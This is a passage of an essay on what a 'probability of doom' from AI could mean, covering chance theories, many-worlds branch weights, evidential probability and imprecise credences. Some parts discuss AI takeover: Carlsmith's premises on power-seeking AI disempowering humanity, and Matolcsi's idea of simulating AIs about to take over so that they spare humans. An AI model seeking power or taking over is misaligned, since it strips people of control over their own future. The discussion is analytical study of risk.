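Lewis also tried to explain what makes a statement about chance true. His account compares every set of laws that could summarise the whole history of the universe. Some sets are simpler, some are more informative, and some fit better, meaning they give a higher probability to what actually happened. The best system is the set that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit, and the chances are whatever it implies. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, credits Lewis with much of the progress philosophers have made on what chance is.

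This account handles the melted coin well. The coin can have a chance of one half because the best summary of the universe covers coins and their motion in general, and one toss hardly affects it. But that summary depends on future events as well as past ones, so today's chances carry some information about the future. This awkward consequence eventually led Lewis to replace the Principal Principle with a modified version.

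He didn't think best systems would produce intermediate chances in a deterministic world. Barry Loewer quotes him and Popper on this point but thinks best systems can produce them. He proposes adding to the deterministic laws a probability distribution over the ways the universe could have started. Physicists already rely on a distribution of this kind to explain why ice melts in warm water, and a system that includes it is much more informative and only slightly less simple. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* describes the resulting probability as the probability that a system picked at random from those in state B will be on its way to state A. For example, B could be a baseball hitting a window at 40 miles an hour, and A a broken window.

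To apply this to extinction, let B include every arrangement of particles that matches the Earth of September 2026 in every way people could observe. The chance of extinction by AI is then the share of those arrangements, weighted as in physics, that lead to it within the decade. That would answer the question of what should vary between replays of the world, since the observable facts stay fixed and only the microscopic details change. Nobody could carry out the calculation, and the weighting's success with ice and windows is only indirect evidence that it gives the right chance for a catastrophe.

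### Is AI development like a roulette wheel?

The method of arbitrary functions, which Henri Poincaré suggested and Eberhard Hopf later developed, is another way to get chances out of deterministic physics. In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, Strevens explains it with a wheel divided into equal red and black sections. If the starting speed completely determines where the wheel stops, the result switches back and forth between red and black as the speed increases, so the possible speeds form many thin bands of alternating colour.

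Suppose each band is a hundredth of a turn per second wide and the croupier spins the wheel at between 2 and 4 turns per second. That makes 100 red bands and 100 black ones. The croupier may well favour some speeds, but probably favours neighbouring bands about equally. If speeds in a black band are 2% more common than speeds in the red band next to it, red still comes up in 49.5% of the spins from that pair. A croupier with quite different habits will also get red about half the time.

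Strevens calls a system microconstant if the same share of starting conditions leads to the outcome within every small range, provided the range isn't too small. The share for red here is one half, and it would be one third if only a third of the wheel's sections were red. Microconstancy alone isn't enough, because a croupier with superhuman control could choose only speeds in the red bands. Strevens therefore also requires that in nearly all actual long series of spins on wheels of the same kind, the frequencies of different speeds vary smoothly from band to band.

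Chances that meet both conditions support predictions about cases that never occurred. Another 500 spins of the wheel would very likely have come up red about half the time. Strevens contrasts this with an imaginary country that had 200 presidents, 20 of them named James. We have no reason to think a tenth of any further presidents would also have been named James.

AI development fails the second condition, since there has been no long series of civilisations developing superintelligence. Jacob Rosenthal's definition of probability doesn't require such a series. He defines an event's probability as the share of possible starting states that lead to it, provided that this share is about the same in every region of those states that isn't too small. An event that happens only once could have a probability in this sense.

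Extinction by AI probably does not meet Rosenthal's requirement if the starting states differ in large ways, such as whether governments cooperate. Suppose extinction follows from 2% of the states in which governments agree on limits and 40% of those in which they race. If governments agree in 90% of the states, 5.8% of all states lead to extinction. If they agree in only 30%, the figure is 28.6%. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* combines the method with reasonable people's credences about the starting conditions. That works for the wheel because the croupier's habits hardly affect the result, so people who disagree about the likely speeds will still agree on a probability of about one half for red. But people who disagree about how likely governments are to agree on limits would get different probabilities of extinction.

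The comparison with the wheel looks better if we keep everything observable in September 2026 fixed and vary only the motion of air molecules. Within weeks the weather would be different, and over ten years that might change who meets whom, who wins a close election and which laboratory makes a discovery first. Perhaps about the same share of these futures would end in extinction whichever small set of molecular arrangements we started from, in which case extinction would have a stable chance, as the wheel's outcomes do. But if alignment is so difficult that every laboratory would fail, or so easy that none would, the differences in weather would not affect the outcome, and the share would be close to 1 or 0. Nobody knows which of these is true.

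### The true p(doom)

Some philosophers would say the question has no answer. Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, revives a version of von Mises's theory without the infinite sequences. He holds that an event has a numerical probability only if it happens, or could happen, repeatedly under similar conditions, with frequencies that stabilize as the trials accumulate. For whether a particular person will do something, he prefers the word "likelihood" in its everyday sense. By this standard, as by von Mises's, Hubinger's figure was not a probability.

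The table applies each view to extinction by AI within ten years.

| View | Did extinction have a true probability in September 2026? |
|---|---|
| Long-run propensity (Gillies) | No, because nobody can repeat the conditions |
| Single-case propensity (later Popper, Giere, Miller) | Yes: the tendency of the whole world at that date |
| No intermediate chances under determinism (Schaffer) | Yes, but if the world is deterministic it was 0 or 1 |
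| Chances relative to a level (Glynn) | Only if some science has a probabilistic law that covers the case |
| Best system with a distribution over starting conditions (Loewer) | Yes, possibly an intermediate value, but nobody can calculate it |
| Arbitrary functions with actual frequencies (Strevens) | No, because there is no long series of similar cases |
| Stable share of starting states (Rosenthal) | Only if the share is about the same in every region of them |
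| Stable frequencies in repeatable conditions (Vervoort) | No |

A person who says that the true p(doom) is 30% is therefore taking a side in a dispute about what chance is, probably without meaning to. Nadia can avoid the dispute by replacing her three hypotheses about the chance with three about how hard alignment is. She can keep the same 60%, 30% and 10% confidence in them, and use 1%, 10% and 70% as her credences in extinction if each is true. The law of total probability again gives her 10.6%, but she no longer needs to suppose that the world contains a chance of extinction that her figure should match.

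## Many-worlds branch weights and talk of a "fraction of worlds"

Nadia could also express her opinion by saying that alignment is easy in 60% of worlds. People who discuss AI risk online often talk this way. In *what to read on the informal multi world model*, a user of the forum LessWrong asks what theory lies behind talk of "the worlds where the alignment problem is relatively easy". Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that a neglected statistical point makes "low-risk worlds" more likely than people had believed. The meaning of a sentence like "we survive in 10% of worlds" depends on what the worlds are, even though the sentence sounds like a count.

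The worlds in a "fraction of worlds" are usually scenarios. Nadia lists the ways she thinks things might turn out and divides her confidence among them. Only one of the scenarios is real, and the 10% is her credence. Bates's argument is about how to handle uncertain estimates, so it doesn't require more than one universe.

Philosophers use "possible world" for a complete way that everything could have been. Humanity survives in infinitely many possible worlds and dies out in infinitely many others. As with the imaginary copies of the Earth, the share of worlds in which humanity survives has no definite value until someone chooses an order or a set of weights. If Nadia uses her own degrees of confidence as the weights, she is talking about scenarios again.

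In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the worlds are real branches of one universe, and each has a weight determined by physics. On that reading, "10% of worlds" could be a fact about the universe that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Branch weight and the Born rule

A physicist can prepare an electron so that measuring its spin may give either "up" or "down". Before the measurement, the electron is in a superposition, a combination of both states, and each state has a number called an amplitude. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can't be probabilities, but the squares of their sizes are never negative and add up to 1. Under the Born rule, the probability of each result is the square of its amplitude's size. If the amplitudes are 0.949 for up and 0.316 for down, the probabilities are about 90% and 10%.

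In the collapse interpretation, a superposition becomes a single result when somebody measures it. Hugh Everett III proposed in 1957 that this collapse never happens. In his account, the measuring device and the physicist join the superposition, which then contains a physicist who has seen "up" and another who has seen "down". Because each part of the superposition interacts with the surrounding air and light, the two parts quickly stop affecting each other, which physicists call decoherence. From then on, each part behaves like a separate world.

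The weight of a branch is its squared amplitude. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, states the general rule. If an observer's branch has weight w₀, and the later branches in which X happens have a combined weight of w_X, then

P(X) = w_X / w₀.

On this view, the chance in September 2026 that AI would kill everyone within ten years was the share of our branch's weight that leads to extinction by September 2036. It could be 10% even though the laws are deterministic. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, adds that these chances avoid the difficulty that made Lewis modify the Principal Principle. The weights of future branches depend only on the laws and on history so far, so knowing them gives us no inadmissible evidence about which future we will see.

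### Why counting branches fails

Even if the branches are real, we have to use their weights, rather than count them, to get probabilities that match experiments. Suppose the physicist measures ten electrons, each prepared to give "up" with a weight of 90%. There are 1,024 possible sequences of results, and we can treat each as one branch. Only 56 of them contain eight or more ups, so counting gives that outcome a probability of about 5%. But those 56 branches hold 93% of the weight, which is roughly how often physicists would find eight or more ups if they repeated the experiment many times.

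Counting branches also gives inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a measurement produces one up branch and one down branch, so "up" has a probability of one half. The physicist in the up branch then measures something unrelated that has two possible results. Two of the three branches are now up branches, so the probability of "up" has risen to two thirds. Dividing the probability equally at every split removes the inconsistency, but Saunders points out that this rule still contradicts the Born rule and would allow signals to travel faster than light.

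Real branches don't come in definite numbers. Opening the laboratory door disturbs the air, heat and light in countless ways, all of which involve branching, and the total depends on how finely we distinguish the branches. Their combined weight doesn't depend on this choice, just as cutting the iced half of a cake into more slices doesn't change how much that half weighs. Saunders shows in *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) that counting branches does work if they are divided so that each has equal weight, and that the result then agrees with the Born rule.

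Alastair Rae concludes instead, in *Everett and the Born Rule* (2008), that Everett's theory is false. He thinks probability could only enter the theory if every branch counted equally. Since the number of branches fluctuates wildly, experiments would then be unpredictable, which they aren't. To answer him, a defender of Everett has to explain why a branch with more weight should matter more than one with less when both are real.

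### The Deutsch–Wallace argument

David Deutsch offered such an explanation in 1999, and Wallace turned it into a formal proof. The proof starts from a person's preferences between bets, without assuming any probabilities.

Suppose an electron has equal amplitudes for "up" and "down". One bet pays £100 on "up" and another pays £100 on "down". After the payment, somebody destroys all record of the result, leaving only the money. Both bets now lead to the same physical state, in which the branches with the £100 have half the total weight and those without it have the other half. Someone who cares only about what happens has no reason to prefer either bet, and so should treat "up" and "down" as equally probable.

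Now suppose a bet pays on "up" for an electron with a 90% weight for "up". After the person in the up branch is paid, further measurements could divide that branch into nine parts with a weight of 10% each. If the person doesn't care about these splits, the bet is worth the same as one that pays on nine of ten equally weighted results, so "up" should count as 90% probable. Wallace extends the argument to other weights and prizes, and concludes that a rational person who knows the weights must bet as if they were probabilities. The Principal Principle, which other theories of chance have to assume, would then follow from the physics and the requirements of rational choice.

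The proof requires that the person doesn't care about splitting as such, and that their preferences agree with those of their future selves. Wallace defends both requirements on practical grounds. Branching happens all the time and nobody can count the branches, so nobody could act on a preference for more or fewer of them. If people's preferences constantly conflicted with those of their future selves, they couldn't carry out any plan.

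Critics object that someone who knows every result will happen has nothing to be uncertain about. Saunders replies with the case of a physicist who keeps her eyes closed during the measurement. Afterwards there are two physicists, neither of whom knows which branch she is in. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), by Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll, derives the Born rule from this kind of uncertainty. Hilary Greaves argues in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* that no uncertainty is needed, because people can care about each of several future selves for the same reasons they would care about a single one.

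Emily Adlam's objection in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) is harder to answer. Decision theory is about how to act, so Wallace's proof can show at most that it is rational to act as if one's credences followed the Born rule, not that the corresponding beliefs are true. Wallace accepts that the proof is not a full solution, since it doesn't explain how probability works when scientists weigh the evidence for quantum mechanics itself.

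Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, argues against treating branching like ordinary risk. Someone who chooses among branching futures knows that real people will bear the worst result, whereas a gambler who loses was only unlucky. In the version that Wallace discusses, the chooser should act like a just ruler, who wouldn't let one subject suffer terribly so that others could prosper. Applied to AI, this would mean that a policy with a 1% weight of extinction condemns billions of real people. Wallace replies that anyone persuaded by this can treat terrible outcomes as far worse and still use the weights. A person who refused to accept even a tiny weight of terrible suffering could hardly justify everyday acts such as crossing a road.

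The dispute is still open. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) lists probability among the main conceptual problems for many-worlds.

### A credence of 50% is not a weight of 50%

Even if branch weights are chances, a p(doom) is not an estimate that some particular share of the branches is doomed. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave an example in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a 2024 post by David Matolcsi. Somebody might be evenly split between the hypothesis that civilisation can "bumble its way into AI alignment" and the hypothesis that it is "nowhere near up to this task". Suppose 2% of the weight ends in catastrophe if the first is true and 98% if the second is. The person's credence in catastrophe is

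0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.5,

but they are certain that the weight is not 50%.

The forum post *Quantum immortality* has an example that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Before going to sleep, a man guesses the tenth digit of π, which he doesn't know. During the night, seven quantum coins are tossed, and he survives only if his guess was right or all seven land heads. His credence in surviving should be 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128, or about 10.7%. But the weight of the branches in which he survives is 100% if he guessed correctly and 0.8% if he didn't, because the tenth digit of π is the same in every branch.

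*The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) suggests that almost all our beliefs, apart from those about fundamental physics, are about where we are in the branching universe. That may be true of beliefs about who will win an election. But if the difficulty of alignment is a fact about computer science, it is the same in every branch, like the digit of π, and someone who says that alignment is easy "in 60% of worlds" can't be talking about branches.

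### How much quantum events change history

The total weight of the branches with a catastrophe can be far from both 0 and 1 only if quantum events grow large enough to change what happens to humanity. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012), Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips argue that quantum events can decide an ordinary coin toss. Quantum fluctuations in water jostle the proteins in nerve cells, which changes how many of the cells' channels are open at a given moment. This shifts the timing of the nerve signals that control the toss. They offer this as a plausibility argument based on a simplified model. Wallace thinks most branching probably comes from chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly.

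Soares and Matolcsi disagreed about how far this affects the fate of humanity. Soares said he wouldn't be shocked if the branches where we live and the branches where we die differed in weight by a factor of around 2⁷⁵ (38 billion trillion). Matolcsi thought the world was more chaotic than that, and gave the example of a war over Taiwan that might halt chip production. He also pointed out that quantum fluctuations had determined Soares's conception. If fifty years of such fluctuations could barely change the odds of solving alignment, he argued, nothing Soares did in his life could change them much either. Soares replied that he found the extreme ratio much more likely over years than over decades, because in fifty years quantum events can change who is born.

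That distinction seems sensible, but it makes a ten-year forecast hard to classify. Ten years is long enough for tiny physical differences to change elections and discoveries, but most of the people who will build or regulate AI by 2036 are already alive.

Nobody can measure the total weight of the branches in which AI causes a catastrophe. Physicists estimate squared amplitudes by preparing the same state many times and recording how often each result occurs, but they can't repeatedly prepare the Earth of September 2026. Observers in one branch also can't see the others.

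### What would change if the branches are real

Most decisions would be the same under many-worlds. Wallace notes that a person who follows the Born rule in a branching universe would make the same choices as someone who treats the same numbers as chances in a single world. A comment on the forum page of a user called dotsam has a simpler version: "you can treat fraction of worlds as equivalent to probability".

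The exceptions involve people who care about more than the total weight of each outcome. Suppose a government must choose between two AI policies. It knows that one leads to extinction in practically every branch and the other in practically none, but has no idea which is which. If it picks one itself, its credence in extinction is 50%, and nearly all the weight will have the same outcome. If it lets an evenly weighted quantum measurement decide, its credence is still 50%, but about half the weight is certain to end in extinction and the rest in survival. Someone who only adds up the weights would be indifferent between these options. Someone who wants above all for humanity to survive somewhere would favour the measurement, while someone who shares Price's worry might reject it because it makes extinction certain in about half the branches, by weight.

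Some people take comfort in the idea that humanity will survive in at least some branches. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of "worlds" warns against assuming this, since AI might kill everyone in every branch that descends from the present. That warning is hard to reconcile with the claim in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* that essentially every physically possible outcome happens in some branch, although the surviving branches could have a minute weight. The commenter grants that people much like us may well survive in branches that separated from ours centuries ago, but says this "does not significantly reduce my sadness".

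The same comfort would also justify ignoring ordinary dangers. If many-worlds is true, almost any house fire goes out by itself in some branch, but that is no reason to do without a smoke alarm. The people in the other branches are just as real, and if Deutsch and Wallace are right, what happens to them should matter in proportion to the weight of their branches.

Matolcsi proposes that people in branches where alignment succeeds could help those in doomed branches by simulating AIs that are about to take over and rewarding the ones that spare their humans. A real AI in a doomed branch couldn't be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation, so it might leave us a planet. Soares objects that the surviving branches may have too little weight to make the offer worthwhile. If the doomed branches outweigh them by 2⁷⁵ to 1, the survivors could spend everything in their universe and still not secure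 a single star for the doomed branches.

Believers in quantum immortality take a more personal comfort from many-worlds. They expect always to find themselves alive, because nobody experiences a branch in which they are dead. Even if they are right, their argument gives no reason to expect that anyone else will survive. *Quantum immortality and AI risk* describes such a case, "AI kills everyone except me", in which the survivor lives on in the ruins or as the AI's hostage.

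## Probability as the support that evidence gives

A juror who wonders whether a suspect is guilty wants to know how strongly the evidence supports guilt. She isn't asking about a chance, because the suspect either did it or didn't, or about how confident she happens to feel. Some philosophers think many probabilities are degrees of support of this kind, which they call logical or evidential probabilities. If they are right, an event can have a probability without repetitions, physical tendencies or branches.

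*A Treatise on Probability* (Keynes, 1921) gives the classic account. It compares calling a claim probable to calling a place three miles away, which means nothing until we know where the distance is measured from. A probability is likewise relative to a body of evidence. New evidence gives us a new probability without making the old one wrong, just as walking towards a town doesn't make it false that the town was three miles from home. On this view, someone who put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% in 2023 and puts it at 20% now may have been right both times.

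Keynes held that the relation between evidence and claim is objective and that we must ultimately grasp it by direct judgement, but he denied that it always has a numerical value. When the steamship *Waratah* disappeared off South Africa, insurers quoted rates of 75%, 83% and 78% on different days. The rate rose as time passed and when unidentified wreckage was found. It fell when ships set out to search and when people remembered a similar vessel that had drifted for two months without serious damage. It was obvious whether each piece of news should raise or lower the rate, but Keynes thought the figures themselves were, within wide limits, arbitrary. He believed that we can calculate a probability only when we can divide the possibilities into equally probable cases.

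### The principle of indifference

We usually find such cases with a rule that Keynes named the principle of indifference: if we have no reason to favour any of several alternatives, they are equally probable. The rule works well when a prize is behind one of three doors.

Suppose Clara knows nothing relevant about AI. She reasons that a catastrophe will either happen or not, and gives it a 50% chance. Then she lists three futures, in which AI brings prosperity, changes little or causes a catastrophe, and gives each a 33% chance. Then someone tells her that a catastrophe would require six steps. She treats the steps as independent, gives each a 50% chance, and gets 0.5 to the sixth power, or about 1.6%. The principle of indifference seems to permit all three answers.

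Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) has an argument with six premises about what will happen by 2070. The table shows his probabilities beside Clara's.

| Premise | Carlsmith, given the earlier premises | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 50% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 50% |
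| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 50% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% |
| All six | about 5% | 1.6% |

Carlsmith's figures are conditional probabilities, so he can multiply them without assuming that the steps are independent. (In May 2022 he added that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.) He worried that the number of premises might affect the answer, since people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. He therefore restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This agreement is only a weak check, because he was trying to keep his answers consistent. Clara has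 no judgements to keep consistent, and the same change would raise her estimate from 1.6% to 12.5%.

The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose we know only that a laboratory will need between one and three years to solve alignment. If all durations in that range are equally probable, there is a 50% probability that it will take less than two years. But the laboratory's speed must also be between a third of the job and the whole job per year. If all speeds in that range are equally probable, there is a 50% probability that the speed is above two thirds of the job per year, which means finishing in less than a year and a half. These answers can't both be right. Keynes's own example uses the same numbers for the volume and density of a substance.

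Keynes kept the principle but restricted it to cases where, as far as we know, none of the alternatives divides into further alternatives of the same form. It therefore applies to the six faces of a die but not to a claim and its denial, so Keynes would have rejected Clara's 50%. The restriction removes the contradictions but leaves her without a probability for her claim.

### Learning from past cases

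Rudolf Carnap tried to calculate degrees of support from the structure of a language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), his method lists every complete description of the world that a simple language allows and gives each a weight. The support that evidence e gives to hypothesis h is the total weight of the descriptions in which both are true, divided by the total weight of those in which e is true.

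Suppose a language can express only whether nuclear weapons cause a global catastrophe and whether AI does. It then allows four descriptions: both do, neither does, only nuclear weapons do, and only AI does. If each description has a weight of 1/4, the probability that AI causes a catastrophe is 1/2. It is still 1/2 after we learn that nuclear weapons don't cause one, so with equal weights we can't learn about one technology from experience with the other.

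Carnap therefore gave equal weight to each possible number of catastrophes. None, one and two get 1/3 each, and the two descriptions with exactly one catastrophe share their third, so they get 1/6 each. Then

P(AI does | nuclear weapons don't) = (1/6) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 1/3.

Laplace's rule of succession gives the same answer, because it also assumes that every proportion is equally probable. Keynes thought the rule absurd, since it gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a generalisation after a single instance.

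Carnap later allowed a whole family of rules. If s_j of the s cases so far were of kind j, and there are k possible kinds, the probability that the next case is of kind j is

(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ).

The parameter λ (lambda) can be any positive number, and the higher it is, the less the evidence counts. With two kinds and λ set to 2, the formula is Laplace's rule, which gives the following result for four dangerous technologies that caused no extinctions.

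| λ | Probability that the next technology causes extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 100 | 48% |

The probability also depends on how many kinds of outcome we distinguish. With λ at 10, it falls from 36% to 24% if we distinguish extinction, a lesser disaster and no disaster instead of only extinction and survival. Logic doesn't determine which λ or which list of kinds to use, so it is hard to see why the result should count as the logical probability of extinction.

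### Later theories

The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a more general rule. Among all the probability assignments that fit what we know, we should choose the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

With natural logarithms, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33. If Clara learns nothing, the rule still gives each of her three futures 33%. If her evidence then requires a probability of at least 60% for prosperity, the rule gives prosperity 60% and the other two futures 20% each. Her evidence and her list of futures together determine these probabilities. If she divides "AI changes little" into "progress stalls" and "governments halt it", the probability of catastrophe falls from 20% to 13%.

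Jaynes required that equivalent statements of a problem receive the same probabilities, which sometimes leaves only one possible assignment. This requirement helps with geometry problems that have a clear symmetry, but nobody has found a comparable symmetry among the possible futures of AI.

Jon Williamson builds maximum entropy into a theory called objective Bayesianism. He requires a person's credences to obey the rules of probability, to match any chances the evidence reveals, and otherwise to be as even as possible over the possibilities that the person's language can express. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Williamson acknowledges that the result depends on the language but replies that the choice of language encodes some of our evidence. This reply is plausible for chemistry, where generations of experiments have shaped the vocabulary,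 but less plausible for a list of AI futures whose author chose the number of entries arbitrarily.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson takes a person's evidence to be everything the person knows, and the evidential probability of a hypothesis h to be P(h | that evidence). P is an initial distribution that "measures something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation". An Anthropic employee who knows unpublished test results would therefore have a different evidential probability of catastrophe from a newspaper reader, even if both felt equally worried. Williamson declines to say how to calculate P because he thinks demands for such definitions do harm in science too.

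Frank Ramsey questioned Keynes's theory in *Truth and Probability* (1926) before developing one based on a person's own degrees of belief. He said that he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and pointed out that other people disagreed about them.

### One right answer or several?

Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in any given claim. Permissivists think the same evidence sometimes allows several.

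Roger White argues for uniqueness on the ground that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. He says that if the evidence at a trial allowed a juror to be confident of either guilt or innocence, she might as well choose between them by tossing a coin. Permissivists reply that she isn't choosing at random, because she applies standards she has reason to trust, even if other reasonable people have different ones. They can also appeal to William James, who thought people were free to believe anything consistent with the evidence.

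Orthodox Bayesians are extreme permissivists, since they require only that credences be consistent and be revised by Bayes' rule. Suppose Sam and Tess read the same arguments about AI and agree about the force of the evidence, judging what they have read to be ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Sam started at 0.1%, so his odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. Tess started at 50% and ends at 91%.

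Published estimates are even further apart. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* lists figures from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 95–100% (Yudkowsky). It offers the analogy of cardiologists who study the same scans and put the probability of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. We would conclude that some of them were incompetent.

Someone who accepts uniqueness can say much the same about AI. If all these people have the same evidence, at most one of the numbers is right, and most of the forecasters have misjudged it. But people who have read the same arguments don't have quite the same evidence. Some have worked in a laboratory or remember how earlier predictions about AI turned out. Their social circles differ too. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about these risks are heavily selected for being worried about them, and he expects this to distort his thinking. So uniqueness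 allows a good deal of reasonable disagreement, though probably not a range from 0 to nearly 100%.

A permissivist can explain the range by different starting points, as with Sam and Tess, without approving of every number in it. She might think that the evidence allows anything from 2% to 40%. She has a particular reason to reject exactly 0%, because under Bayes' rule no evidence could ever raise it. Cosmos Institute calls Andreessen's 0% "a logical impossibility", which is too strong, since 0% breaks none of the rules of probability.

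The example of the cardiologists doesn't settle the dispute. They have seen thousands of patients whose hearts later failed or didn't, and that experience should have brought their opinions together. Nobody has had similar feedback about AI catastrophe, so we should expect estimates to vary widely whether the evidence allows many answers or supports a single one that is very hard to find.

### How much evidence there is

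Somebody who heard about AI risk yesterday and somebody who has studied it for ten years might both put the probability of catastrophe at 10%. Keynes thought that two such probabilities could differ in weight, his term for the amount of relevant evidence behind them. The probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. New evidence can move it up or down, but always adds weight. Keynes compares an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with one that holds them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but it has more weight in the first.

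Bayesians can represent some of this difference without a second number. If we draw a white ball from the unknown urn and put it back, we may well become more confident that the next ball will be white. If we do the same with the urn whose contents we know, the probability stays at one half. Viktor and Nadia both gave 10.6%, but they differed in the same way, since a study about deception changed only Nadia's estimate.

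Keynes wasn't sure that weight had much practical importance. It seems sensible to gather more evidence before acting, but at some point the value of more evidence no longer justifies the delay, and he could find no principle for deciding when to stop.

Also in 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. People face risk when they can calculate the odds, as in roulette, and uncertainty when they understand the situation too poorly to calculate them. AI catastrophe looks like a clear case of uncertainty. Many Bayesians reply that the distinction makes no difference to rational choice, because a person can always express a degree of belief and act on it. Cosmos Institute objects that expressing degrees of belief about AI makes uncertainty look like risk, even though these estimates lack the feedback from the world that makes estimates of risk trustworthy.

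An experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg suggests that many people treat known and unknown chances differently. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they are trying to maximise their expected winnings, the first preference makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if blue is more probable than red, so no single set of probabilities can justify both.

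A strict Bayesian may conclude that these people are making a mistake. They may also suspect that the person offering the bet has fixed the urn, which is often wise in real life. Defenders of imprecise probability think the choices can be reasonable even if nobody is cheating.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

An imprecise probability represents an opinion as a set of probability assignments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the set as a committee in which each member has a precise opinion that fits the evidence. For Ellsberg's urn, every member assigns red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3.

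Clara's six steps show how precise numbers can lead to a range. She got 1.6% by assuming that the steps were independent, which nothing in her evidence supports. If her evidence gives only a 50% probability for each step, the probability that all six happen could be anything from 0%, if some of them exclude one another, to 50%, if they always happen together. Choosing a single number in that range requires an assumption about how the steps are related.

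A range can also mean that a person has a precise opinion but can't tell exactly what it is. Carlsmith found that trying low and high values for his premises gave overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%, and he treats this instability as a reason not to put much weight on his numbers. Defenders of imprecise probability make the stronger claim that even someone who knew her own mind perfectly might have no single credence, because her evidence doesn't support one.

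Jon Williamson objects that using a range of probabilities can leave people unable to decide. If a policy's expected benefit runs from very bad to very good, it is unclear how to compare the policy with doing nothing. Defenders of ranges reply that the choice really is this unclear, and that giving a precise number would only hide it.

### Ranges that widen or never narrow

Learning something can widen a probability range, which philosophers call dilation. In Roger White's example, Ben knows nothing about a claim, X, so his range for it is 0 to 100%. Ann knows whether X is true. She covers the markings on a fair coin, then writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" showing.

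Before the toss, every member of Ben's committee gave heads 50%. Now the coin shows heads if X is true and tails if it isn't, so each member now gives heads the same probability as X. Ben's opinion about heads has gone from exactly 50% to the whole range between 0 and 100%. The same would have happened if "not X" had landed face up, so he could have predicted the change before the toss.

Defenders reply that the result does bear on heads for anyone who thinks X is either more likely or less likely than not. If a hundred people with different precise opinions about X watched the toss, they would also start in agreement about heads and end up disagreeing, without any of them being unreasonable. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, argue that similar losses of opinion are rational in a much broader class of theories, so dilation isn't unique to imprecise probability.

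Inertia is a more serious problem for using ranges for AI. Suppose Ben's range for catastrophe is also 0 to 100%, and he then gets evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1,000. Committee members at 0 and 100% stay where they are. The others move up, but every value in between is still held by some member who started lower. The range is therefore still 0 to 100%, and more evidence of this kind will not narrow it.

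The statistician Peter Walley accepted this result. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state from which nobody should expect useful conclusions, but a range that covers nearly all probabilities can narrow. If Ben starts with 1% to 99%, the same evidence raises the bottom of his range to 91%. Weaker evidence that only multiplies the odds by four changes his range to 3.9% to 99.7%. Another proposal changes the rule for learning to remove committee members who thought the evidence extremely improbable. Seamus Bradley argues that some imprecise probabilities still do better than precise ones at learning from evidence and at ignoring irrelevant differences in how a problem is presented.

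Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is widespread if the committee has to include every opinion compatible with the evidence. Excluding some of them allows Ben to learn, but it may conflict with the principle that his beliefs should reflect only his evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* examines this dilemma. The choice of cut-off can also greatly affect the result. If Ben had started with a range from 0.01% to 99.99% instead of 1% to 99%, the evidence that multiplied the odds by 1,000 would have raised the bottom of his range to only 9%, not 91%.

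## Probability as readiness to bet, when extinction bets cannot be collected

Someone who can't say how strongly the evidence supports a claim may still know what she would pay for a bet on it. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s both used bets to define credence. In de Finetti's version, a ticket pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. A person's credence in the claim is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If that price is 30 cents, her credence is 30%. The definition doesn't depend on a reference class or physical tendency, so it works for a single election as well as a long series of coin tosses.

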